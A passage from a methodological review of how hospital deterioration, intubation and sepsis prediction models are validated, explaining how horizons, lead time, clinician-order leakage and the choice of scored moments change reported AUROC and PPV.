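Even accurate records can mislead, because they partly show what staff already suspect. If a doctor has ordered an urgent blood gas test and a chest X-ray, the prediction of a model that uses those orders may only reflect the doctor's suspicion. Vent.io's inputs include the time since each vital sign and laboratory value was last measured, which partly depends on how worried staff are. The Virginia models that Callcut's group tested avoid this by using only signals from the bedside monitor.

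### The 2026 meta-analysis

Abdoli and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of machine-learning models that predict intubation in pneumonia, 87% of them about COVID-19, and pooled 26. The pooled AUROC was 0.79, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 71%. In a group where doctors intubate one patient in ten, those figures give a PPV of 22%, or between three and four false alarms for every true one.

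That estimate is probably too high, because the reviewers took only the best model from each study, at its best threshold, and small studies with poor results were missing from the literature. They think the true AUROC could be 0.75 or lower.

They also split the studies by prediction horizon:

| Horizon | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5 | 0.73 | 65% | 49% |
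| 48 hours | 4 | 0.57 | 49% | 70% |
| 72 hours | 4 | 0.83 | 64% | 83% |
| Any time in the stay | 13 | 0.86 | 82% | 74% |

The differences in the table between one, two and three days must come mainly from the studies. Models appear able to predict intubation within one day or three days but do little better than guessing for two. Nothing about patients would produce that pattern, since everyone intubated within 24 hours has also been intubated within 48.

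The four 48-hour studies had little in common:

| Setting | Patients | Share with the event | AUROC in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Northwell Health | 11,525 | 8% | 0.77 |
| United States | 3,447 | 20% | 0.86 |
| France, intensive care | 279 | 40% | 0.94 |
| Italy | 267 | 56% | 0.84 |

The models may have predicted different events. *Machine learning in predicting respiratory failure in patients with COVID-19 pneumonia*, from the group behind the Italian study, describes a 48-hour forecast of moderate to severe respiratory failure, which a patient can have without being intubated.

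All four studies reported an AUROC far above the pooled 0.57. The pooling method probably explains the gap. The reviewers fitted a summary curve to one pair of sensitivity and specificity values from each study rather than averaging the AUROCs, and each pair depends on the threshold the developers chose.

*A Machine Learning Prediction Model of Respiratory Failure Within 48 Hours* (Bolourani, Brenner and colleagues, 2021), the Northwell study, reports a specificity of 99.4% but a sensitivity of only 5.1% at the model's threshold. The model's scores ranked patients with an AUROC of 0.77, but treating it as a yes-or-no alert at that threshold gives an AUROC of only (0.051 + 0.994) ÷ 2 = 0.52. The second American study used a threshold with 99% sensitivity and 74% specificity. The two studies' results are so far apart that they barely determine a curve, and the confidence interval for the pooled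 48-hour specificity runs from 4% to 99%.

The same thing happened when the reviewers grouped studies by algorithm. Models built with XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, had a pooled AUROC of 0.52, but the XGBoost studies that reported an AUROC had values from 0.77 to 0.86.

The studies also define "horizon" differently. Bolourani's group made one prediction from emergency department data, covering the 48 hours after admission. VentNet, a San Diego model that Shashikumar (2021) developed for hospitalized patients, makes predictions throughout the stay, up to 24 hours ahead. To determine whether a longer horizon helps, researchers would need to test one model at several horizons on the same patients.

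### Models for ward patients and models for the ICU

Individual models are easier to interpret, provided the population is clear. Most of the well-documented ones cover patients who are already in intensive care.

| Model | Patients | Horizon | AUROC on patients like the training group | AUROC on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVE (Dziadzko and colleagues) | All adult admissions | 48 hours in training | 0.87 | 0.90 at a fifth hospital |
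| Vent.io (Lam and colleagues) | ICU | 24 hours | 0.90 | 0.73 in Boston, 0.87 after retraining there |
| Siu and colleagues | ICU, scored once on arrival | 24 hours | 0.86 | None |
| Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic analysis of high-flow nasal cannula therapy and non-invasive ventilation* | ICU, already on high-flow oxygen or mask ventilation | 48 hours | 0.88 | 0.73 on earlier patients at the same hospital |

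APPROVE comes closest to meeting the needs of a ward. It is a random forest, which combines the estimates of many decision trees, and was trained on half of 68,775 admissions to four hospitals in New York and Minnesota. On the other half, it clearly outperformed NEWS (0.74) and MEWS (0.68).

The fifth hospital belonged to the same New York health system as two of the first four, but it used a different brand of EHR. Over ten weeks in 2017, software there scored patients every four hours across 2,258 admissions. APPROVE's AUROC was no longer clearly better than that of MEWS or NEWS. But at thresholds that caught about two-thirds of events, APPROVE flagged 5% of patients who had no event, compared with 14% for MEWS and 25% for NEWS.

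Only 35 patients had an event, so all of these figures are rough. Another 33 patients died or needed a ventilator in the emergency department before the software calculated a first score, so it could not have predicted almost half of the hospital's events. Ward staff also received alerts during the test, and an alert that led them to treat a patient in time to prevent an event counted as a false alarm. Because the label includes death, the 0.90 does not measure how well APPROVE predicts intubation alone.

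Vent.io, VentNet's successor, was developed on 26,045 ICU stays in San Diego. In a silent trial there in January 2024, it had an AUROC of 0.91 and a PPV of 24%, but only 16 of the 276 patients went on a ventilator. As with DETERIO, some of its developers co-founded a company that sells such tools.

The developers then ran the model on 35,534 ICU stays from a Boston hospital, and the AUROC fell to 0.73. Retraining on a quarter or more of the Boston training data brought the AUROC back to an acceptable level. Part of the drop may come from how ventilation was labeled. The Boston database lacks ventilation records from units other than the emergency department and the ICU, so the test probably included patients already ventilated elsewhere. That could be why 15% of Boston patients counted as ventilated, compared with 5% in San Diego. Retraining may have fitted the model to Boston's record-keeping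 as well as its patients.

Siu's model differs from a ward score because it makes one prediction when a patient arrives in the ICU, after staff have already decided that the patient is in danger. Half of the patients intubated within 24 hours were intubated within about four and a half hours, so the warning was often short. The reported PPV of 73% comes from a test set with equal numbers of intubated and other patients. In the full group, where 13% needed intubation, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 28%.

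The model from Fu's group starts even later, when patients are already on high-flow oxygen or mask ventilation. The group tried 15 methods and chose the best based partly on results from 202 patients, 41 of whom needed intubation within 48 hours. Picking the highest of 15 results on so few cases tends to exaggerate accuracy. The second test, which the group calls external, used 408 patients from the same Boston hospital in earlier years, so it tests the model on a different period but not at a different hospital.

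Three of the four models in the table were trained or given their second test on data from that one hospital, whose ICU records researchers can use for free.

The Virginia models had a stricter test of whether they work at other hospitals. Callcut's group ran three of them, unchanged, on 9,828 admissions to ICUs in San Francisco. The AUROC was about 0.75 for predicting intubation within 24 hours and 0.78 for predicting it within four. On average, patients' risk scores did not become significantly higher than they had been 12 hours earlier until about five hours before intubation. That leaves time to prepare for a safer intubation, but is well short of the 12 to 24 hours that Pearce's panel wanted for preventing one.

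### COVID-19 models on later patients

In *EventScore*, Hammoud, Prasanna and colleagues (2021) tested qSOFA, a three-item bedside score, on patients at a New York State hospital during the first wave of COVID-19, most of whom were positive for the virus. Its AUROC was 0.74 for death, 0.60 for ICU transfer and 0.57 for ventilation. The score predicted ventilation no better than ICU transfer, although ventilation might seem the better label.

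Statlender's group tested whether a COVID-19 model stays accurate over time. They developed four versions on patients admitted to an Israeli hospital between March 2020 and February 2021, then tested them on the 881 patients from the following year, most of them on wards. Each hour, the models estimated the chance that a patient would go on a ventilator six to ten hours later. The AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.94 on the later patients, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 on the earlier ones.

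The two best versions also used breathing-support settings that doctors had entered, so their inputs included some information about treatment decisions. Without those settings, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.89.

The drop is small, but the models were tested at the same hospital, and only on how well they ranked patients. Abdoli's group argue that models trained on the severe, unvaccinated cases of early 2020 overestimate how many later patients will need a ventilator. AUROC does not measure that error. The Israeli researchers also fixed the false-alarm rate at 20% on the new patients, so we can't tell from their results how many false alarms the old threshold would have caused.

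### Outside tests since 2025

Pearce's panel, which included several of Vent.io's developers, found that few models for respiratory failure had been validated on live patients, citing APPROVE as an example. Because hospitals intubate at different points, the panel favoured predicting each step up in breathing support, from nasal oxygen to high-flow oxygen to a ventilator, and adjusting models to each site.

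*RMS* (2025) describes a system that predicts respiratory failure from low blood oxygen, an outcome that depends less than intubation does on when a doctor chooses to act. It was trained on ICU patients in Switzerland and also tested in an Amsterdam ICU. In the main study patients, it caught 80% of events with a PPV of 45%, and it flagged 65% of events more than ten hours ahead. All of these patients were in intensive care, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would work on wards, where this kind of failure is rarer and nurses take measurements less often.

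The same system forecasts how many ventilators an ICU will need 8 to 16 hours later, with an average error of 0.4 ventilators per 10 patients. The influence of doctors' habits on the label is not a flaw for this forecast, because those habits help determine how many ventilators the unit will use.

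## How does the time window change a model's measured accuracy?

Comparing time windows for the same model and patients helps show how the window affects accuracy, which the pooled intubation studies could not show.

### One ward at four horizons

In an invented group of 1,000 ward stays, a model scores every patient every hour. In 960 stays, the patient goes home after 96 hours without deteriorating. In the other 40, the patient deteriorates at hour 48 and scoring stops. Real wards are similar. At Yale, Edelson and colleagues found a median stay of 96 hours, and 4.6% of stays included a transfer from ward to ICU or a death on the ward.

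The model makes 960 × 96 = 92,160 predictions for patients without an event and 40 × 48 = 1,920 for patients with one, or 94,080 in all. With a 6-hour horizon, only the last six predictions before each event are labeled positive, which gives 240 positives, or 0.26% of the total. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of positives.

Now suppose the model alerts more often as the event gets closer. It alerts on 20% of predictions made 24 to 48 hours ahead, 40% of those made 12 to 24 hours ahead, 60% at 6 to 12 hours and 80% in the last six hours. For patients who never have an event, it alerts on 5% of predictions. It produces 5,328 alerts in total, whichever horizon the testers choose.

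| Horizon | Positive predictions | Share of all predictions | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 240 | 0.26% | 80% | 94.5% | 3.6% | 0.87 |
| 12 hours | 480 | 0.51% | 70% | 94.7% | 6.3% | 0.82 |
| 24 hours | 960 | 1.02% | 55% | 94.8% | 9.9% | 0.75 |
| 48 hours | 1,920 | 2.04% | 38% | 95.0% | 13.5% | 0.66 |

(The AUROC is again the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

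Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 48 hours almost quadruples PPV and lowers AUROC from 0.87 to 0.66, although the nurses would have received the same alerts. PPV rises because some alerts that count as false at 6 hours count as correct at 48. AUROC falls because the longer horizon also counts earlier hours as positive, when the patient still looked much like others on the ward, and the model misses most of those cases.

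The AUPRC of a model that guesses also rises with the horizon, from about 0.003 at 6 hours to 0.020 at 48 hours. An AUPRC of 0.02 is therefore several times better than guessing at 6 hours but no better than guessing at 48 hours. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023), the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUPRC of 0.039 at the 12-hour horizon. This was more than five times better than guessing, because the outcome followed within 12 hours for only 0.7% of its predictions.

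The model has its best AUROC at the 6-hour horizon. But at that horizon, an alert ten minutes before the event counts as correct, while one seven hours before counts as a false alarm, even though it might have given staff time to prevent the event.

### The same effect in real hospitals

The researchers in the Epic validation ran the index silently at eight hospitals in the American Midwest in 2021, then tested its scores at several horizons. (They call these horizons "lead times".)

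| Event | 3 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ICU transfer | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Death | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The AUROCs for ventilation and ICU transfer fall steadily, as on the invented ward. The AUROC for death barely moves, probably because many patients who die in hospital have been very ill for days, so their scores are already high three days before death. A model can rank these patients well without indicating when they will get worse.

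In several of the studies reviewed in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (2021), models were less accurate when they predicted further ahead. Most models in the review made predictions 30 minutes to 72 hours ahead.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each system they fixed the alert threshold at the level that caught 60% of the visits with sepsis, then measured PPV at different horizons. The table gives the range of PPV across the four systems.

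| Horizon | AUROC | PPV | High scores to check per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Rest of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% | 4–8 |

At the university hospital in Oregon, the same model's share of correct alerts could truthfully be reported as one in four or one in 60, depending on the time window.

Developers can train a model for more than one horizon. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes F-WIN, a 2026 model for children's wards that combines gradient-boosted models trained at horizons from 1 to 24 hours. Testers still have to choose a horizon to measure its AUROC, which was 0.93 at eight hours.

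### Leaving a gap before the event

If a doctor decides at 18:00 to move a patient to the ICU and a bed comes free at 20:00, every high score in those two hours counts as a correct prediction of the transfer, even though the staff are already handling the emergency. Scores from this waiting period make up a larger share of the positive cases when the time window is shorter.

Testers can exclude these scores by leaving a gap between the prediction and the start of the window. With a 6-hour gap and a 24-hour horizon, a prediction is labeled positive only if the event comes 6 to 24 hours later. It makes more sense to drop predictions made in the last six hours before the event than to label them negative, which would count alerts during an emergency as false alarms.

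On the invented ward, adding this gap to the 24-hour horizon lowers sensitivity from 55% to 47%, PPV from 9.9% to 6.5% and AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71. Much larger drops occur in practice. The 2021 review cites an AUROC of 0.88 at the onset of deterioration and 0.74 four hours earlier.

The gap between a prediction and the start of its time window should match the time staff need to respond, which is minutes for a cardiac arrest team and perhaps half a day for a doctor trying to keep a patient off a ventilator. Too long a gap excludes patients who get worse abruptly, such as someone with a blood clot in the lung, even though a model might give useful warning an hour ahead.

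Models may sometimes correctly predict a crisis that staff already know is under way. The Epic researchers reviewed the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found no case that staff could clearly have prevented. Most of these patients were already known to be critically ill or had moved to the ICU appropriately for closer monitoring. Fifty records are too few for a firm rate, and earlier treatment might still help a patient whose decline nobody could prevent.

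### Why published AUROCs cannot be lined up

A hospital choosing between two models will naturally compare their published AUROCs. Gerry and colleagues (2020) looked at 84 studies that validated early warning scores, and the tests had little in common:

- Death was an outcome in 66 studies, unplanned ICU admission in 22, and a combination of the two in 17. Many studies tested more than one outcome.
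- The rest of the hospital stay was a horizon in 58 studies, and 24 hours in 56.
- Death at any time in the stay was the most common pairing of outcome and horizon, but only 26 studies used it.

The AUROCs ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.96. The reviewers did not pool the results for any score because the outcomes and time windows differed too much and too few studies compared scores on the same patients. Chance also adds to the spread, since a quarter of the studies had fewer than 35 patients with an event.

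The Epic index's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 depending on the event and the time window, which is about half the gap between the worst and best results in the whole review. If one vendor reports 0.88 for death within a day and another reports 0.72 for ICU transfer within a day, the difference could come entirely from the choice of event.

Gerry's group recommend a time window of a few days at most. Warning signs of a particular event are unlikely to appear earlier than that, and a score tested on events over the rest of the stay or over 30 days mainly identifies people who are generally unwell. Such a score may be good for deciding who needs a senior review on admission, but a nurse can't use it to detect that a patient's condition has changed in the past few hours.

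### Warning time depends on when the hospital acts

Models at two hospitals can have the same AUROC but give very different amounts of warning. In *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (2021), Jalali, Tang and colleagues used about 200,000 admissions to three hospitals and trained a separate model for each hospital to predict unplanned ICU transfer. They counted an alert as correct if the transfer came at any later point in the stay. They also tested a simple rule the hospitals already used, which raises an alert when any of five laboratory results crosses a limit.

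| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Model's sensitivity at 75% specificity | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Model's median warning | 2.7 days | 4.0 days | 0.4 days |
| Simple rule's median warning | 2.4 days | 2.1 days | 0.3 days |

The three models have indistinguishable AUROCs, and the third has the highest sensitivity, but it gave a median of only about ten hours' warning while the others gave days. The researchers attributed this to the hospital, which sent a larger share of its patients to the ICU and sent them sooner, leaving less time for a warning. Two findings support that explanation. The simple rule gave the same short warning at that hospital, and the third model's median warning rose to 2.8 days when the researchers left out patients transferred within 24 hours of admission.

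A short lead time is not always a bad sign, since Hospital 3 may well be the safest of the three hospitals for a patient who is getting worse. A long lead time can be misleading because age, the most important input in all three models, does not change during a hospital stay. An alert four days before a transfer may only reflect that the patient is old and frail, and a test that counts any later transfer as confirmation cannot distinguish such an alert from a real warning.

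Lead time also varied between hospitals in the sepsis study. At Emory, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 and its alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis. In Oregon, the AUROC was 0.85 but the median lead time was 10.3 hours. Most of Emory's cases began in the emergency department (72%, compared with 44% in Oregon), where the model had little time to give a warning.

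### Predicting before staff suspect trouble

Even a long lead time can mislead, because it is measured to the recorded event, and staff may have noticed the problem well before then. The noon alert for the woman with pneumonia came eight hours before her transfer. But if her doctor had already ordered a chest X-ray and a blood gas test at 11:00 because she looked worse, the alert came an hour after the doctor began to worry.

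As with intubation, a model that uses orders as inputs may only be reflecting the doctor's suspicion. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how informative the timing of a test can be. Patients with an abnormal white blood cell count live longer on average than patients with a normal count from a test taken at an unusual hour. The unusual hour suggests that a doctor already had a reason for concern.

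The group tested how well a model can predict outcomes from this kind of information by training neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The inputs were basic details about the patient and the hospital, plus the list of items charged on the first day, such as tests, drugs and scans. They included no vital signs, test results or notes. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full EHR. For a stay of a week or longer it was 0.82 against 0.86, and for readmission within 30 days it was 0.71 against 0.77.

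These are not ward deterioration models, and the comparison is loose because the full-record model came from two other hospitals. The comparison also does not prove that the full-record model relied on the same clues. It does provide a baseline, though, since a model that uses orders as input and reaches 0.89 for hospital death may have learned only what the doctors' own actions already reveal.

A direct test of the time window's effect is to discard every prediction made after staff began to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotics among its inputs. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored each stay by its highest prediction up to a cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the time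 of the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The usual test includes predictions made up until the patient meets the criteria, so it counted many made after staff had begun to act. Without those predictions, the model did no better than guessing.

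Part of the drop occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first treatment order and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran's group also built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied on doctors' orders, though less than the raw drop implies.

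The cut-off also shortens the records of patients with sepsis, who met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. The highest of a few scores tends to be lower than the highest of many, so if the patients without sepsis kept their longer records, that alone could push the AUROC down, even below 0.5. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that cutting the data in this way changes which patients and moments are included and the share of positive cases, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how much the model depended on clinicians.

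The second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better in a similar test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the earliest antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the four health systems. The median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the order. The 2024 result therefore does not apply to the newer model. However, these hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients, and its alerts were live. Some orders may have been responses to an alert, which would make the model seem to detect sepsis before staff did. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases.

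Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running the same version silently, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. When the model alerted before sepsis, the median lead time was two hours, measured to when the patient met the sepsis criteria, not to when staff first suspected a problem.

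### What counts as suspicion?

Nobody records the moment of suspicion directly, so all of these tests use a recorded action in its place. Yang's group describe the drawbacks of each option. A note saying "suspected infection" is close to the thought, but doctors often write it hours late. An order has a reliable time, but it may follow a routine screening rule rather than a worry. Treatment comes later still, after the decision. In Kamran's data, the choice changed the AUROC, which was 0.53 with a cutoff at the blood culture order and 0.61 with a cutoff at the fluid order. The researchers therefore advise testers to choose the action in advance and repeat the analysis with others.

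Yang's group also propose a stricter test for claims that a model detects deterioration before staff do. Reviewers read each record only up to a given hour, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient had visibly departed from the expected course. The test then compares when the change became visible, when the model alerted and when staff acted. Suppose reviewers decided that the woman's 06:00 readings were enough to show she was getting worse. An alert at 08:00 would have come after the deterioration was visible but three hours before the doctor's 11:00 orders, which is the help ward staff want from a model. An alert at 04:00 would have been a forecast, and the noon alert gave the doctor no new information. Yang's group present no data on the test, which requires someone to read the records hour by hour.

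For models of general deterioration, the evidence is thinner and less direct. Churpek's 2026 chart review suggests that staff often act before the alert for infections, since many patients had received antimicrobials before their eCART score rose, but much less often for patients who need blood-pressure drugs. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) covers 5,114 hospital stays with a rapid response call, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest. In 87% of them, staff had sent at least one message about the patient in the 24 hours before the event, and in 46% they had sent one in the last six hours. These messages don't prove that staff were worried, because the median stay had nine messages and many must have been routine. An alert may add the most for patients in the other 54% of stays, where nobody had sent a message for at least six hours.

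## How does the choice of moments to sample and score change the result?

In the Midwestern validation, the Epic Deterioration Index made about 300 predictions per stay. Developers decide which of these predictions to train a model on, and testers decide which to count. The choices are separate, so a developer can train on a few moments from each stay and test on all of them. Five schemes are common:

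- Testers can count every prediction (the observation level), which is also called sliding-window or continuous scoring.
- They can draw one moment at random from each stay, so that a patient who stays for three weeks counts no more than one who stays for two days.
- They can find the event in the record, count back a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and use the score at that moment. A patient without an event has nothing to count back from, so testers pick a random moment or count back from discharge.
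- They can take the highest score of the stay, the usual encounter-level method.
- They can count only the moments when staff would consult the model, for example when a nurse takes vital signs.

Whichever moments researchers choose to sample and score, they need to drop predictions made after the event. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to end treatment.

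Researchers have not settled on which moments to score. Of the 48 studies reviewed in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020), 34 scored each stay once, 12 scored every set of observations and two did both. Of the 36 that scored by stay, 18 used a single score, mostly the first recorded, and 13 used the highest.

### One ward scored five ways

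The invented ward from the previous section shows how much the choice of moments matters. Its model alerts on 5% of predictions for the 960 patients who go home after 96 hours. The other 40 patients each deteriorate at hour 48, and the model alerts on 80% of their predictions in the six hours before that.

Scoring whole stays requires two more assumptions: a deteriorating patient's alert stays on once it starts, and the false alerts among the 960 come from 192 patients who are each on alert for 24 hours. The last row of the table also assumes that nurses check each patient every six hours, or every hour during an alert. Schemes that need a horizon use 24 hours.

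| Moments counted | Cases | Positive cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 94,080 | 960 | 55% | 95% | 10% | 0.75 |
| One random hour per stay | 1,000 | 20 | 55% | 95% | 17% | 0.75 |
| Three hours before the event, or a random hour | 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 95% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Highest score of the stay | 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 14% | 0.80 |
| When nurses check | 20,120 | 600 | 88% | 75% | 10% | 0.82 |

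The alerts are the same in every row. Drawing one hour per stay raises PPV from 10% to 17% because hourly scoring counts a patient who deteriorates at hour 48 half as much as one who stays for 96 hours. Counting back from the event gives the best figures, including a PPV of 40%, only because it samples each deteriorating patient when an alert was most likely to be on, so nurses on this ward would find a smaller share of alerts correct.

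In the last row, PPV stays at 10% while AUROC rises to 0.82. Because patients are checked hourly during an alert, every alert hour counts, but only one in six quiet hours does, even when the model is missing a deteriorating patient. NEWS2 is also sampled unevenly in practice, since nurses are supposed to take vital signs more often when the score is high.

### Counting back from the event leaks the future

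If doctors move a woman with pneumonia to the ICU at 20:00, a tester who scores each patient 12 hours before the event uses her 08:00 score. But at 08:00 nobody on the ward knows she will be transferred that evening, so nobody can single out that score. Her nurses have to interpret every score as it appears, along with the scores of patients who will never need the ICU.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the resulting error temporal bias. They demonstrated it with childbirth, because the course of the preceding months is well known. They selected 30,000 women from 2015 American insurance claims who gave birth between February and December, and 30,000 of the same age and area who did not. They trained models on one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women.

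These models did best when the researchers tested them on claims from the same point before birth. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used everyone's January claims to predict who would give birth that year. Models trained and tested on January claims had accuracy between the two.

Most of the new errors were missed births. A woman who gave birth in November was not yet pregnant in January, but the models had been trained only on future mothers who were about six months pregnant. They therefore predicted with high confidence that she would not give birth. Models trained on January claims made suitably uncertain predictions for such women. A neural network, the more complex method, did better than logistic regression on the aligned test but worse on the January test.

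Childbirth is an extreme case, as the researchers acknowledge, because pregnancy begins abruptly and most illnesses develop gradually. They also simulated levels of a blood protein linked to heart attacks, whose published effect came from samples taken at the time of the attack. If levels had risen gradually beforehand, sampling patients at random times would have shrunk the effect to between a sixth and two-thirds of the published size. Nobody had measured the patients' earlier levels, so that range depends on how the researchers assumed the levels rose.

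*Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018) measured the bias in 49,909 admissions from a Boston ICU database, 5,244 of which ended in death. A model trained and tested on moments 24 hours before death or discharge predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.963. That test was easy because patients a day from discharge look much healthier than patients a day from death.

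They then tested the models on moments counted forward from admission, which a hospital could use in practice. Models trained on moments counted back from the event had an AUROC of 0.831, and models trained on moments counted forward had 0.882. The pattern was the same for predicting low blood potassium. Models trained by counting back had an AUROC of 0.897 when tested on moments chosen the same way but 0.740 on the realistic test, where models trained by counting forward had 0.829. So aligning patients to the event made the test too easy and also produced a worse model.

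Yuan's group suggests three remedies. Developers can sample at random times before the event, as long as the range reaches back to before the decline began. They can use many moments from each patient, weighted by how common each kind of moment is. Or they can start from a moment that staff can identify at the time, such as admission.

### Sepsis on Danish wards

The most direct comparison of schemes on ward patients concerns sepsis. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (2021), Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues trained and tested five algorithms under each of four schemes, using 19,976 admissions to a Danish regional hospital, 6.25% of them with sepsis. The table gives the best result for each measure, which did not always come from the same algorithm. The last column is the AUPRC of random guessing.

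| Moments used | Negative cases per positive | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before sepsis, or a random time | 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 0.063 |
| Every 6 hours | 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Every 6 hours, once there were signs of organ failure | 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Whenever staff recorded an early warning score | 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 0.004 |

AUPRC falls from 0.466 to 0.007 mostly because positive cases become much rarer when every six-hour step is scored. The first figure is about seven times better than guessing and the second about five times. The models that made predictions when staff recorded a score did nearly 50 times better than guessing. They also had more complete data, since heart rate was never missing at those moments but was missing 37% of the time in the six-hourly data.

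Rarity cannot explain the gap in AUROC. The time window cannot explain it either, because sepsis should be harder to recognize exactly 12 hours ahead than at the later moments that the six-hourly scheme also counted as positive. The models may have picked up clues from how the moments were chosen. Consistent with this, the model trained to recognize sepsis 12 hours ahead treated high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis, which is medically backwards, while the models trained under the other schemes did not. Lauritsen's group concluded that the model with the best figures had little or no clinical value.

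The study's researchers point out that their patient selection also relies on future information. They excluded stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, but no hospital knows on the first day how long a patient will stay.

Choosing different moments to score can move AUROC and AUPRC in opposite directions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discarding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered AUROC to 0.75 and raised AUPRC to 0.38.

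### One sepsis model in Boston and Berlin

Scoring patients at a fixed time before the event can lower a model's AUROC instead of raising it. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) tested a neural network trained on ICU stays in Boston, without changing it, on 40,132 ICU stays in Berlin. With hourly scoring and a six-hour horizon, its AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin, a drop that reflects the change of hospital. Scoring the Berlin patients only once, six hours before sepsis, lowered the AUROC further to 0.61. Using the highest score from each stay gave about the same result as hourly scoring.

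For patients without sepsis, these tests counted back from the end of the record, usually discharge. The researchers repeated the tests after pairing each of these patients with one who developed sepsis. They cut the record of the patient without sepsis so that both records ended the same number of hours after admission. In Boston, this matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for the single score before sepsis and by 0.06 for hourly scoring. The model's risk estimates for patients without sepsis fell as they neared discharge, so scoring them then had made them easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. In Berlin, matching changed both results very little, so the size of the bias can differ between sites.

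A fixed formula shows the same sensitivity to the choice of moments. *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* compares NEWS with a new score in patients recovering from heart surgery, for events within 24 hours. The researchers split the data in three ways to develop and test the new score, and the AUROC of NEWS, which has no weights to refit, changed each time:

- 0.754 with a random split
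- 0.717 when they developed the new score on data from before 2017
- 0.833 when they developed it on the first 90% of each patient's observations

The last split probably looks best because patients in the final tenth of a stay are either nearing an event or recovering before they go home.

### Why long stays have high peaks

Matching had the opposite effect on the highest-score method. It raised the AUROC by 0.04 in Boston and 0.08 in Berlin.

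A patient's highest score depends partly on how many times the patient is scored. Suppose a stable patient has a 1% chance of a false alert each hour, independent of the hour before. The chance of at least one false alert after n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 21% after one day, 38% after two and 62% after four, even though the patient is no sicker. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the chance rises more slowly.

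The AUROC falls when patients who stay well have longer records, as may have happened in the Michigan sepsis test. When the deteriorating patients have longer records, the AUROC rises and the model looks better than it is. Lichtner's group therefore considers matching essential for this method.

Long stays also affect training. Sherman's group first trained a model on daily predictions from every patient, so patients with long stays supplied most of the examples. When they drew six random predictions from each patient instead, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

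### The Epic index per prediction and per stay

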